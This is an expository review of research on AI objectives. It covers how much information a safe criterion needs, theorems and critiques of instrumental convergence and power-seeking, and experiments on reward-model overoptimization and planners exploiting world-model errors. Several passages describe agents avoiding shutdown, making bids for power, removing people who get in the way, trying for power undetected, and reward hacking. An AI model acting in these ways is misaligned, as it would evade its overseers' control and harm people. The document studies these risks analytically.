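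The criterion must be specified before a group is drawn. The planner then picks the highest-scoring outcome in that group. If the criterion contains no information about safety, that outcome is safe with probability 0.01. Raising the probability to 0.5 takes at least 2.33 bits for that group. Because nobody knows in advance which group will be drawn, and information about one group gives no information about any other, the criterion needs at least 2.33 bits for each of the billion groups.

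Concentrating on some of the groups doesn't reduce the information needed. Guaranteeing a safe top outcome in half the groups and leaving the rest to chance would take an average of 3.3 bits per group. The full theorem also covers outcomes with degrees of value and policies that lead to a mixture of outcomes.

### Are 2.3 billion bits too many?

A yes-or-no judgment provides at most one bit. If 10,000 people each made one judgment every ten seconds, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, they would make 2.3 billion judgments in about four months. Real judgments overlap and contain mistakes, so more would be needed, but a large company or a government might still be able to collect them.

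Storage isn't an obstacle either. A reward model with seven billion parameters, like the larger one that Kwa and colleagues tested, takes up 112 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. That is nearly 50 times the minimum, although much of what a network stores is unrelated to people's values.

Marklund and colleagues arrive at a far larger figure, possibly millions or billions of terabytes. They suggest that one outcome for the AI that maintains the grid's software might take terabytes to specify, because an outcome is a whole history of requests, data and logs. A sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of these outcomes.

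That estimate assumes that finding a safe outcome takes as much information as describing one, but the two amounts can be very different. If one outcome in a billion is safe, picking out a safe one from a shared list takes about 30 bits, however long each entry is. For $d$ to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, $b$ would have to be a decimal point followed by nearly five trillion zeros. Lowering $b$ from 0.01 to one in a billion raises the minimum only from 2.3 billion to 14 billion bits.

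Attainability has a much greater effect, because the minimum is inversely proportional to it. If the most attainable outcome has a chance of one in a million, 2.3 million bits, about the size of a short book, are enough to meet the bound. If its chance is one in $10^{30}$, no dataset could be large enough. The paper's "millions or billions" is a guess about this quantity, which nobody has measured.

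The theorem also counts information from every source. Matthew Barnett's proposal to use a language model's judgments as the criterion takes only a short instruction, but anything the model learned about people's values from vast amounts of human writing counts towards the total. The theorem therefore doesn't refute Barnett's proposal. It doesn't support it either, because having enough bits is necessary for safety but not sufficient.

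### When similar outcomes have similar value

The main theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. Under this assumption, learning that one outcome is terrible provides no information about an otherwise identical outcome in which a van is a different colour. No real criterion would have to be learned one outcome at a time, and models that learn from examples are useful because they generalize.

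Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second theorem for outcomes that come in known kinds. All outcomes of one kind have the same value, and the values of different kinds are independent. The formula is the same, except that $p$ is now the attainability of the most attainable kind. A planner only needs to reach some outcome of that kind, so $p$ can be much higher and the minimum much lower.

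They argue that this won't help much in practice. In their example, all outcomes of a given kind are attainable in exactly the same circumstances, so adding more outcomes to a kind never makes it easier to reach, and the minimum stays in the billions of bits.

This result depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose instead that each kind contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable. The planner then has about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being able to reach at least one outcome of a given kind, and the minimum drops from 2.3 billion bits to about 2,300. With a billion outcomes of each kind, it drops to about 4 bits. Real outcomes presumably fall between these extremes. A plan that fails because a road is closed often has a close substitute, whereas a cure that conflicts with basic biology may have none.

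Much also depends on how finely people divide the outcomes. If every exact history counts separately, attainability is tiny, but assuming independence is absurd. Independence is more believable for broad kinds of outcome, but a planner can reach some of these reliably. One might be "everything carries on much as before", which a planner could usually bring about by doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues observe that an AI that does nothing in the grid example preserves the contemporary value. If such an outcome is nearly always attainable, $p$ is close to 1 and the minimum is only two or three bits.

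This fits the common-sense view that a criterion for leaving things alone can be simple. The minimum may be much higher for a planner that has to make large, unfamiliar changes, but the theorem doesn't distinguish between the two cases, because its safety threshold is never higher than the contemporary value.

Both theorems also assume that people's values are unrelated to which outcomes are attainable. That is doubtful if, as Russell argues, the world is roughly how people's choices have made it. People have learned to want many things that are within reach, and have arranged the world to keep many of them within reach. A criterion could use that connection, and the theorems don't give a minimum for such a case.

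### A little optimization

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a very poor criterion can be useful if the planner doesn't optimize it too strongly. They add a KL penalty like the one developers use in training language models, except that $\lambda$ now multiplies the score instead of the penalty, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger optimization. The base policy, $P_0$, picks at random among the best policies that someone could choose without knowing anything about the world or people's values. When $\lambda$ is zero, the planner follows $P_0$ and gets the contemporary value.

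They prove that for any limit on the number of bits, however small, some criterion within that limit and some positive $\lambda$ give a result above the contemporary value. The only substantial condition is that the policies in $P_0$ sometimes differ in true value. They call this "Goldilocks' Law" because the right amount of optimization is more than none but less than the maximum.

The proof builds a criterion by shrinking true value by a factor $k$ and adding random noise. When the planner first begins to optimize, its expected result improves at the rate

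$$\left.\frac{d\hat V}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=0} = k\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{P_0}(V)\big]$$

where $\hat V$ is the planner's expected true value and the variance measures how much the policies in $P_0$ differ. Both factors on the right are positive, so a small amount of optimization must help. The noise can be large because it favours bad policies as often as good ones.

The theorem shows that some gain exists, but with a very small $k$ it could be negligible. The theorem also gives no method for finding a safe $\lambda$, and it assumes that the criterion's errors are random, whereas a real criterion's errors may be systematic. Quantilizers offer a more practical guarantee, provided they have a safe base policy.

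The theorems leave a wide gap between slight and full optimization. The lower bound applies to a planner that knows its world exactly and always finds the policy with the highest expected score. No real planner can do that for open-ended problems. Marklund and colleagues show that a "sufficiently capable" agent with too little information in its criterion will fall below the threshold, but they don't show how capable the agent must be. A planner that compares ten thousand policies might be well short of that level of capability or well past it, and experiments are a better guide here than the theorems.

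### Criteria that people can change

The criterion must cover a billion contingencies because it is set before the planner learns what is attainable. In the simple case, if people could wait until after the draw, they would need to provide information about only one group, and the minimum would fall from 2.3 billion bits to about 2.33 bits.

In practice, people might let the planner investigate, ask it which kinds of outcome it could bring about, and only then judge those outcomes. A planning oracle allows something like this, and so does a planner that asks about doubtful cases as it works. Marklund and colleagues recommend research on such methods. They suggest that people could correct the planner as they watch it act, and that the planner could ask about outcomes it is unsure of and learn what people want by observing the world.

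Some methods for correcting a criterion come with guarantees. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that a corrected criterion can be unhackable when the only policies compared are the one that maximizes it and a trusted reference policy. This is much narrower than Skalse and colleagues' requirement, but it still means that if the planner's chosen policy scores higher than the reference, it is not truly worse.

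People have to correct the criterion before serious harm occurs, and the planner has to accept the correction, as it would have to accept being switched off. If both conditions hold, people need to specify much less at the start because they can change the criterion later.

It is less clear how far the theorems apply to current AI systems. Marklund and colleagues write that their results cover any objective produced by modern industrial methods of AI development. But a system trained on an objective may not maximize it. Developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen, so it no longer learns. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that such a system does not explicitly optimize a consequentialist objective when people use it, though it might behave as if it did. They leave the conditions under which frozen systems are safe to future work.

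A frozen system can still be a planner in the full sense. If developers connect a fixed reward model to a program that generates thousands of plans and carries out the highest-scoring one, the combined system optimizes a fixed criterion every time it runs, even though none of its parameters change. The theorems are more relevant to such a system than to a language model that only answers a question, and they become more relevant as the combined system's search gets stronger.

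## Whether the best plans for most goals involve taking power

A planner with an incomplete criterion may just do its job badly. If a hospital's planner scores deliveries only by how many minutes they take, most of its bad plans will involve reckless driving, which endangers a few people on the road. An incomplete criterion threatens everyone only if high-scoring plans tend to involve gathering resources, resisting interruption or removing obstacles.

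According to the thesis of instrumental convergence, the best plans for most goals do involve taking power. Stephen Omohundro argued for the thesis in 2008, in a paper on "basic AI drives", and Bostrom gave the standard statement in 2012. Bostrom claimed that some things would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow recounts in *Instrumental Divergence* that both writers expected an advanced AI to try to survive, keep its goals, improve itself and acquire resources. In one of Bostrom's examples, an AI wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It could calculate more digits with more computers, so it has a reason to acquire computers without limit and to remove any people who might get in the way.

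### Counting goals in a small decision tree

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of this thesis into a theorem. A small decision tree shows how it works. A robot stands in a corridor and can either press its own off switch or go through a door into a hall. From the hall it can enter a kitchen, a library or a workshop, where it stays for good. The robot cares only about where it ends up, and its goal gives the four possible end states the scores 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. There are 24 possible orders:

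| End state that scores 10 | Number of goals | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 6 | Switch |
| Kitchen | 6 | Door |
| Library | 6 | Door |
| Workshop | 6 | Door |

The robot goes through the door under 18 of the 24 goals. None of these goals includes a wish to survive; the robot stays on because three of the four possible outcomes are rooms behind the door. Each goal that gives "off" the score of 10 can be turned into three goals that favour the door, by swapping that 10 with the score for any one of the three rooms.

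The general result concerns two branches of a much larger environment. Suppose the larger branch contains a matching copy of every end state in the smaller one, and the two don't overlap. (An end state can also be a loop that the agent repeats for ever.) Then, for any goal $R$,

$$\#\{R' : \text{larger branch is best}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' : \text{smaller branch is best}\}$$

where $R'$ runs through every way of rearranging $R$'s scores among the states. Environments often represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, while an agent that stays on can reach many others. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, dying at once leads to one "game over" screen, and staying alive leads to thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues conclude that most goals make it optimal to avoid shutdown in such environments.

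They define an agent's power in a state $s$ as how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[V^{*}_R(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $V^{*}_R(s)$ is the best total reward the agent can get from $s$ onwards with goal $R$, and $\delta$ is how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for already being in $s$, and the fraction keeps the total from growing without limit. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the robot's power is 3/4 in the hall, the average of the highest of three such numbers, and 1/2 once it is off.

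Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to more power than another but is the better choice for only a third of goals.

The theorem about end states assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees all of them, and that it acts optimally to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future. Its claim about "most" goals also depends on giving every rearrangement of a goal equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements are more likely than others, because designers usually try to specify good goals. They add that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power, and that nobody yet understands formally when gaining power in their sense would take it from others.

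### Agents that are not optimal

In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extended the result to agents that are retargetable but not necessarily optimal. An agent is retargetable, roughly, if changing its goal can change where it ends up. If every goal that leads an agent to the smaller branch yields $n$ distinct goals that lead it to the larger one, then at least $n$ times as many goals lead to the larger branch. For the robot, $n$ is 3. A robot that presses the switch whatever its goal isn't retargetable, so the result doesn't apply to it.

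Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. In the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the early algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, whatever its designers rewarded. An algorithm that explores more of the game would stay in that room if the key there earned more reward than a sword elsewhere, and leave if the rewards were swapped. On this view, weak agents seem harmless because they can't yet carry out plans that require power. The result is less worrying if an agent can be retargeted between immediate actions but not between final outcomes.

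Turner later had reservations about how people used the first theorem. Developers use rewards to change a neural network, but the trained network need not aim at reward. Turner now says that the first paper strongly encouraged the assumption that it does, and that optimal policies are a misleading starting point for thinking about alignment. Turner thinks the 2022 result has a better chance of applying to realistic agents. *The Veto Variable* (2026) repeats the warning about trained systems and calls it an open empirical question whether today's leading models represent shutdown as undesirable.

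### Random desires

Gallow's main objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow doesn't try to become a billionaire, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth with much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so the reply relies on assumptions about the AI's desires, which the thesis was supposed to avoid.

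To see what follows from rationality alone, Gallow imagines an AI with random desires. Each complete way the world could turn out gets a value drawn independently from a distribution symmetric around the same average. Gallow proves that, given any two options, such an AI is equally likely to prefer either one.

A bias appears when there are three or more options. If the values have a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, then the expected value of option $A$ has standard deviation

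$$\sigma\,\sqrt{\sum_W P_A(W)^2}$$

where $P_A(W)$ is the probability that $A$ leads to world $W$. An option that is certain to lead to one world has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, while one that leads to either of two worlds with equal probability has about $0.71\sigma$. The more widely an option's value varies from one random AI to another, the more often it comes out on top (and also at the bottom). The AI is therefore biased towards options that leave less to chance. The bias can be small: in one illustration with three options, the chances of choosing them are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

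Gallow finds two other biases, towards keeping one's present desires and towards options that allow more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. A new and disruptive AI might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the usual argument about keeping desires, arguing that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

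Gallow's even odds are compatible with the count for the robot. "Off" beats any given room for half of the 24 goals, but it beats all three rooms for only a quarter of them. The door's advantage comes from the bias Gallow describes towards options that allow more choices later. But in real decisions, options that allow more choices also tend to be less predictable, so the biases conflict. In an online discussion, Gallow said it was a difficult question which bias would be stronger.

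Gallow's random desires assign a value to each possible world separately, so an AI could love a world with a billion paperclips and hate an almost identical world with one more. Marklund and colleagues' main theorem has a similar weakness. People give machines goals with much more structure, such as making money or delivering goods quickly, and extra resources help with many of those. Gallow's results therefore count heavily against the claim that nearly any possible agent would seek power, but less against the claim that planners would seek power given the goals they are likely to have.

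### How much power an agent would seek

Thorstad separates Bostrom's statement into two claims and adds a third that the argument for catastrophe needs:

1. Power would help agents achieve many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. Many would pursue it to such a degree that success would mean permanent and catastrophic loss of control for humanity.

Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but not enough to justify robbing a bank, even with no chance of being caught, because other people's welfare, fairness and the law also matter. Even people who pursue some power rarely want to rule the world.

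Thorstad disputes the informal argument that AI systems will be misaligned, meaning that they will have goals people don't want them to have, and that misaligned systems will seize power. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that puts slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but it has no reason to take over the world. It would have a reason only if it cared far too little about human control, or so much about something else that human control hardly counted. Known failures, such as an agent that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests, often involve very simple systems. Thorstad expects more capable systems to avoid such large errors, partly because language models understand morality well.

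The bank example is less reassuring about a planner with a narrow criterion. Thorstad's other values outweigh the money, but a planner that judges plans only by delivery time has no other values to outweigh a faster delivery. The third claim is therefore more plausible for planners that value only one thing than for agents that value many. Thorstad can still ask why anyone would give a very powerful planner such a crude criterion, or why training would produce one.

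Thorstad has three objections to using Turner's theorem here. One is that the theorem is about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown matters if an AI is already trying to do something terrible, but an AI could also avoid shutdown to save the whales. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would go on to accumulate resources at others' expense. Disempowering people might even close off options, as Gallow has argued, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

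The second objection is a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose the designers replace the robot's off switch with the entrance to a network of 1,000 harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep, that it can never leave. Of the 1,003 places where the robot could end up, 1,000 are then in Dreamland, so counting goals as before suggests that it will almost certainly go there. If that is right, people have an easy way to make such agents harmless. If instead a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states in a branch is a poor guide to what the agent will do, and it shouldn't matter that shutdown is only one state.

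The second answer is much more plausible, and it seriously weakens the argument from counting. But instrumental convergence can still be defended by looking at what the states contain rather than how many there are. An agent that wants to fetch coffee can't do so while it is switched off or in Dreamland. Most goals that involve changing the outside world give an agent some reason to stay in it. This argument is narrower than Turner's because it covers only agents with such goals, but those are the agents people have most reason to build.

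Thorstad's last objection is that rearranging an agent's values doesn't show what the agent will do with the values it has. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the values of these two options would make robbery the better choice, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad prefers helping. Adding blackmail and murder to the options creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely. Similarly, training may make some goals far more likely than their rearrangements.

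Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar offered a partial answer in 2023, before Thorstad wrote. According to *The Veto Variable*, they argued that an agent which learns one of the goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. If training never gives an agent a real chance to avoid shutdown, it will earn the same reward under any goals that differ only in what they favour when such a chance arises. Training could therefore actually have produced any of the goals that result from rearranging scores among these untested outcomes.

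But it might not produce them with equal probability. A person who has never had the chance to seize power can still have firm views about doing so, based on everything else they have learned. Counting can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how trained systems extend what they have learned to new situations.

Another critique concerns the first claim. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. It examines whether existing accounts, including one based on raising probabilities, can support the dangerous form of the thesis.

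### What can be proved about power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Gallow and to *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), an earlier version of Thorstad's critique. Tarsney's framework covers any finite decision tree and any agent that maximizes expected utility. The agent's goal is random in a weaker sense than Gallow's: no outcome is favoured in advance, no goal is ruled out, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. The agent's power depends on how many different probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about.

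Tarsney proves that if one branch offers everything another does and something more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the branch widens the agent's range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even accept a small enough risk to reach it. Extra money or energy might come close to widening the range in this way. For branches that can be compared only after relabelling the outcomes, Tarsney proves a weaker result, that the agent is at least as likely to choose the branch with the wider range as the other.

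These results support some traditional examples. An agent that survives can usually get whatever it would have got by dying, simply by doing nothing, and it has other options too. An agent that gains information without giving anything up can ignore it. But most real choices close some options while opening others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict in every case which option a random agent will tend to choose.

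The proof uses two kinds of power that suit different agents. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise one outcome's probability to a half, leaving each of the others at a sixth. The table shows each agent's chance of an outcome it likes:

| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
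|---|---|---|
| Likes every outcome but one | 100% | 83% |
| Likes only one outcome | 33% | 50% |

An agent that would be satisfied with most outcomes wants to avoid the worst one, while an agent that would be satisfied with very few wants a better chance of the best one. Which branch gives an agent more power, in a sense that predicts behaviour, therefore depends on its goals.

Absolute power would satisfy both agents, because it would let them bring about any outcome with certainty. Tarsney concludes that the thesis is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Most of these agents would find such power tempting unless their prospects were already very good or the attempt would require them to give up too much. In a world where many powerful agents limit one another, the thesis may be of little predictive use.

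Tarsney also leaves open how often one agent's gain in power is another's loss. If friends ordering a pizza will each accept whatever toppings anyone suggests, they all have absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and won't defer, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of others'.

This is a good defence of Thorstad's first claim and a limited defence of the second. It doesn't establish the third, and Tarsney doesn't argue that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. But the thesis can matter even if it doesn't hold for nearly every goal. Tarsney remarks that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

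### Modest goals, poor odds and short horizons

Tarsney leaves for later work the question of what an agent would do if a bid for power would probably fail. A simple comparison gives part of the answer. Let $u$ be the expected score of the best ordinary plan, $w$ the score after a successful bid for power, $l$ the lower score after a failed one, and $p$ the chance of success. The bid scores higher only if

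$$p\,w + (1-p)\,l > u, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad p > \frac{u-l}{w-l}$$

With made-up scores between 0 and 1, the chance of success that a planner needs varies enormously:

| Planner's situation | $u$ | $w$ | $l$ | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest goal | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | More than 99% |
| Very hard goal | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | More than 1% |
| Modest goal, failure costs little | 0.99 | 1 | 0.98 | More than 50% |

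Gallow's example of a modest goal is fetching a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. An AI with that goal has no use for advanced technology or hoarded resources, because getting them would only delay the milk. Power can add very little when an ordinary plan almost always works, but even a poor chance of gaining it may be worth taking when ordinary plans almost always fail, because the planner has little to lose.

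Both the request and the criterion the planner optimizes have to be modest. A planner that maximizes the number of quarts it delivers over the next century has an ambitious goal, even if its owner only wanted one quart. The last row of the table also shows why detection matters. If a planner can try for power and go back to work unnoticed when the attempt fails, even a small gain may justify trying. People can make such attempts less attractive by monitoring the planner and stopping it when they catch it trying, provided that being stopped lowers its score.

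A short horizon reduces the value of power because power usually takes time to acquire. Suppose a planner discounts a reward by 10% for each day of delay. If a bid for power would take 100 days to produce its reward, even complete success would be worth only about 0.00003 of its full value, so almost any useful plan that works today would score higher.

The robot's bias towards staying on also depends on its horizon. Suppose every state, including the hall, gives an independent random reward between 0 and 1 for each step the robot spends there. The chance that a random goal sends it through the door is then

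$$P(\text{door}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\delta}{4}$$

If the robot cares almost only about the distant future, $\delta$ is close to 1 and the chance is close to 75 per cent. If it cares only about the next step, $\delta$ is 0 and the chance is 50 per cent, because it compares the hall with being off and ignores the rooms. Turner and colleagues make the same point about agents that look only one step ahead. Even with 1,000 rooms behind the door, the chance is only about 55 per cent when $\delta$ is 0.1.

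A short-sighted planner can still do harm. The false alarm in the medicine example works within minutes by misusing the power of the police, and a planner with a half-hour horizon may still have a reason to stop a dispatcher from recalling the van. But it has no reason to spend years building power. A short horizon, if the planner really has one, therefore counts mainly against Thorstad's third claim.

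A low chance of success is the least lasting protection against a bid for power, because that chance can rise as the planner becomes more capable. For the planner with the very hard goal, a bid for power scores highest only if its chance of success is above 1 per cent. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, the planner will choose an ordinary plan and look safe. If an upgrade raises the chance to 2 per cent and changes nothing else, including the planner's criterion, the bid for power becomes its highest-scoring plan.

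## What happens in practice when optimization pressure rises

The theorems about imperfect criteria allow stronger optimization to raise true value, lower it, or raise it and then lower it. To find out which happens in a real system, researchers have to increase optimization pressure in steps and measure true value separately from the criterion. If true value means human judgment, this is expensive because people have to rate a great many answers before small differences show up.

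### A model in place of human judges

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of people to avoid the expense. They defined an answer's true value as this model's score. The model compared 100,000 pairs of answers from a language model, and the researchers used 90,000 of those comparisons to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimized the language model's answers against each proxy.

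They optimized against the proxy in two ways. Best-of-$n$ sampling generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured optimization pressure by the KL divergence from the original model. For best-of-$n$ this is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so choosing from 10 answers gives a divergence of 1.4 nats and choosing from 1,000 gives 5.9.

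True value rose at first and later fell. Two simple curves fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in true value over the original model, $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted separately for each method. Roughly, $\alpha$ reflects how much early optimization helps and $\beta$ how quickly the benefit wears off.

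Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the peak. With best-of-$n$, true value peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the divergence. If the peak came at 20 answers, the gain would be gone at about 9,700. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's divergence. Beyond that, the optimized model's true value on the fitted curve is lower than the original's, however high its proxy score.

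Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to the original data, since a curve with two adjustable constants can fit many things.

Larger proxies and more comparisons both made the fall less severe. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. A larger language model gave better answers before optimization and gained less from it, but the true value of its answers peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller model's. The larger model therefore did not exploit the proxy any faster, though the researchers compared only two sizes. They also warned that neither model was capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the curves might not hold for models that are.

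Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, but heavy-tailed ones could. Gao and colleagues attribute it to optimization producing answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

A KL penalty didn't solve the problem in these experiments. It had much the same effect as stopping early and did not improve true value at a given divergence. Retraining the proxy on fresh comparisons should help more, according to the researchers' formula. Retraining $k$ times at equal intervals would increase the gain by $\beta d \ln k$, provided the constants stay the same. The researchers did not test this prediction.

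Some training methods adjust a language model directly to fit people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve, including its peak, fits these methods too, with GPT-4's judgments standing in for true value. Correcting for answer length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

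### Choosing the best of many answers

Best-of-$n$ is the cleanest of these tests because a developer can raise the pressure just by generating more answers. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) prove in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that average true value changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so there is never more than one peak to look for. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, which overstates the result, since the theorem also allows true value to rise forever.

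One of their experiments shows how a small flaw can come to dominate. They took 60,000 answers to a single prompt and built a proxy that was exactly right except among its own highest-scoring answers, where higher scores meant lower true value. Suppose the faulty region is the top 5 per cent. The chance that the winning answer comes from that region is then

$$1 - 0.95^{\,n}$$

which is 5 per cent for one answer, 40 per cent for ten and 92 per cent for fifty. From about fifty answers onwards, a softer rule that favours high scores without always taking the highest achieved about 10 per cent more true value than best-of-$n$. This is the situation quantilizers are meant for.

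Khalaf and colleagues also trained small proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons and used them to choose among 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. When true value rose and then fell as optimization increased, a well-tuned softer rule reached the peak and avoided the fall. If optimizing a proxy lowers true value from the start, the best setting is no optimization. But their tuning method needs true scores for a sample of answers, and a developer who could get those easily would have less need for a proxy. They suggest using a stronger, more expensive judge to score the sample. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead proposes treating the scores pessimistically, without changing the reward model.

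Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. They prove that the gain in true value, $\Delta$, obeys

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is how much true value varies between answers, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, more optimization cannot raise this limit, however cleverly the developer uses the data. To double the divergence worth using, a developer has to square the number of relevant comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. Even then the limit on the gain rises by only about 41 per cent.

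In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the measure of true value, and the proxies learned from between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers let each proxy choose from up to 8,192 answers to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest true value it reached. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\ln M$ accounted for 99.2 per cent of the variation in that peak, while $M$ accounted for only 57.1 per cent. Because $\ln M$ without the square root accounted for 99.0 per cent, the steeply diminishing returns are better established than the exact formula. The pattern held when the researchers made about a third of the comparisons wrong.

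This is fairly bad news for anyone who hopes to make a criterion safe under strong search by collecting more ratings, though it is less bad than it sounds because the theory assumes that the true values of different answers are independent, as Marklund and colleagues' main theorem does for outcomes. The theorem also bounds how much optimization can help, but not how far true value falls afterwards.

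### Planners that search a learned world model

Unlike a system that only chooses among answers, a planner that predicts trajectories relies on a world model as well as a selection criterion. Robotics researchers have known for years that relying on a learned model causes problems. In *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, Janner, Du and colleagues (2022) observed that powerful optimizers exploit errors in learned models, and that the resulting plans often resemble adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a classifier mislabel them. Researchers who planned with learned models therefore tended to choose weak search methods.

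Janner and colleagues proposed a model called Diffuser that generates whole trajectories, so that planning becomes almost the same thing as drawing a sample:

$$\tilde p(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\,h(\tau)$$

Here $p(\tau)$ is how likely the trajectory is under a model trained on recorded behaviour, and $h(\tau)$ is larger for trajectories that serve the goal. The factor $p(\tau)$ works somewhat like a base policy, since a trajectory unlike any in the records is chosen only if its $h(\tau)$ is extremely large.

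Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often ordinary search goes wrong. In one task, an agent has to get through a door between two rooms. The planner uses the cross-entropy method: it tries 300 sequences of movements in its world model, keeps the 30 that seem to end nearest the goal, and draws 300 more that resemble them. The standard planner repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the planner's current plan in a simulator after every round.

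The plan succeeded on 56 per cent of 148 problems after 11 rounds, 39 per cent after 30, and 28 per cent after 60. Yet the predicted distance from the goal kept falling over the standard 30 rounds. At round 10, about 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two candidates was real. By round 20 only 44 per cent was real, so the planner was selecting mostly for its world model's mistakes.

The researchers measured actual outcomes with the same distance the planner used, so the criterion did not cause the failure. They traced it to the training data, in which the agent's recorded positions changed by half as much as its positions in the images. The world model had learned to underestimate movement, although an ordinary validation test had shown nothing unusual. The planner exploited this error by choosing movements that were too large. In one case, the model predicted that the agent would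 reach the goal, but the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall.

The world model also could not identify the bad plans afterwards. Its predicted cost distinguished plans that failed from plans that worked about as well as chance. This matters for a planning oracle because its report to the user comes from the same world model. A reviewer who read only a failed plan's predicted consequences would have thought that it worked.

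Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of world model, task and search method. More search was harmful in seven of them, where the final plan failed on 14 to 68 per cent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. It did little or no harm in the other six, where the failure rate on such problems was at most 8 per cent, and zero in two of the six.

Their results also qualify an earlier, more reassuring finding. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) compared the cross-entropy method with a planner that follows the world model's slope towards better scores. On a maze task, the gap between predicted and real results grew steadily for the slope-following planner, while the cross-entropy method had practically no gap. Tian and colleagues, using the same family of world model, also found no lost problems on that maze,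 but the cross-entropy method failed badly on the task with the door.

### Stop sooner or fix the model

The door task allows a direct comparison between limiting the search and repairing what the search relies on:

| Change to the planner | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Keep movements within the range seen in training | 52% |
| Stop the search at its best round | 56% |
| Penalize plans on which five world models disagree | 61% |
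| Check each plan against its own predicted states | 76% |
| Correct the training data | 82% |

The check uses a small extra network that takes two successive predicted states and infers how far the agent moved between them. If the plan specifies a different movement, the planner lowers the plan's score. Stopping early recovered the performance lost in the later rounds, but each of the last three changes did better.

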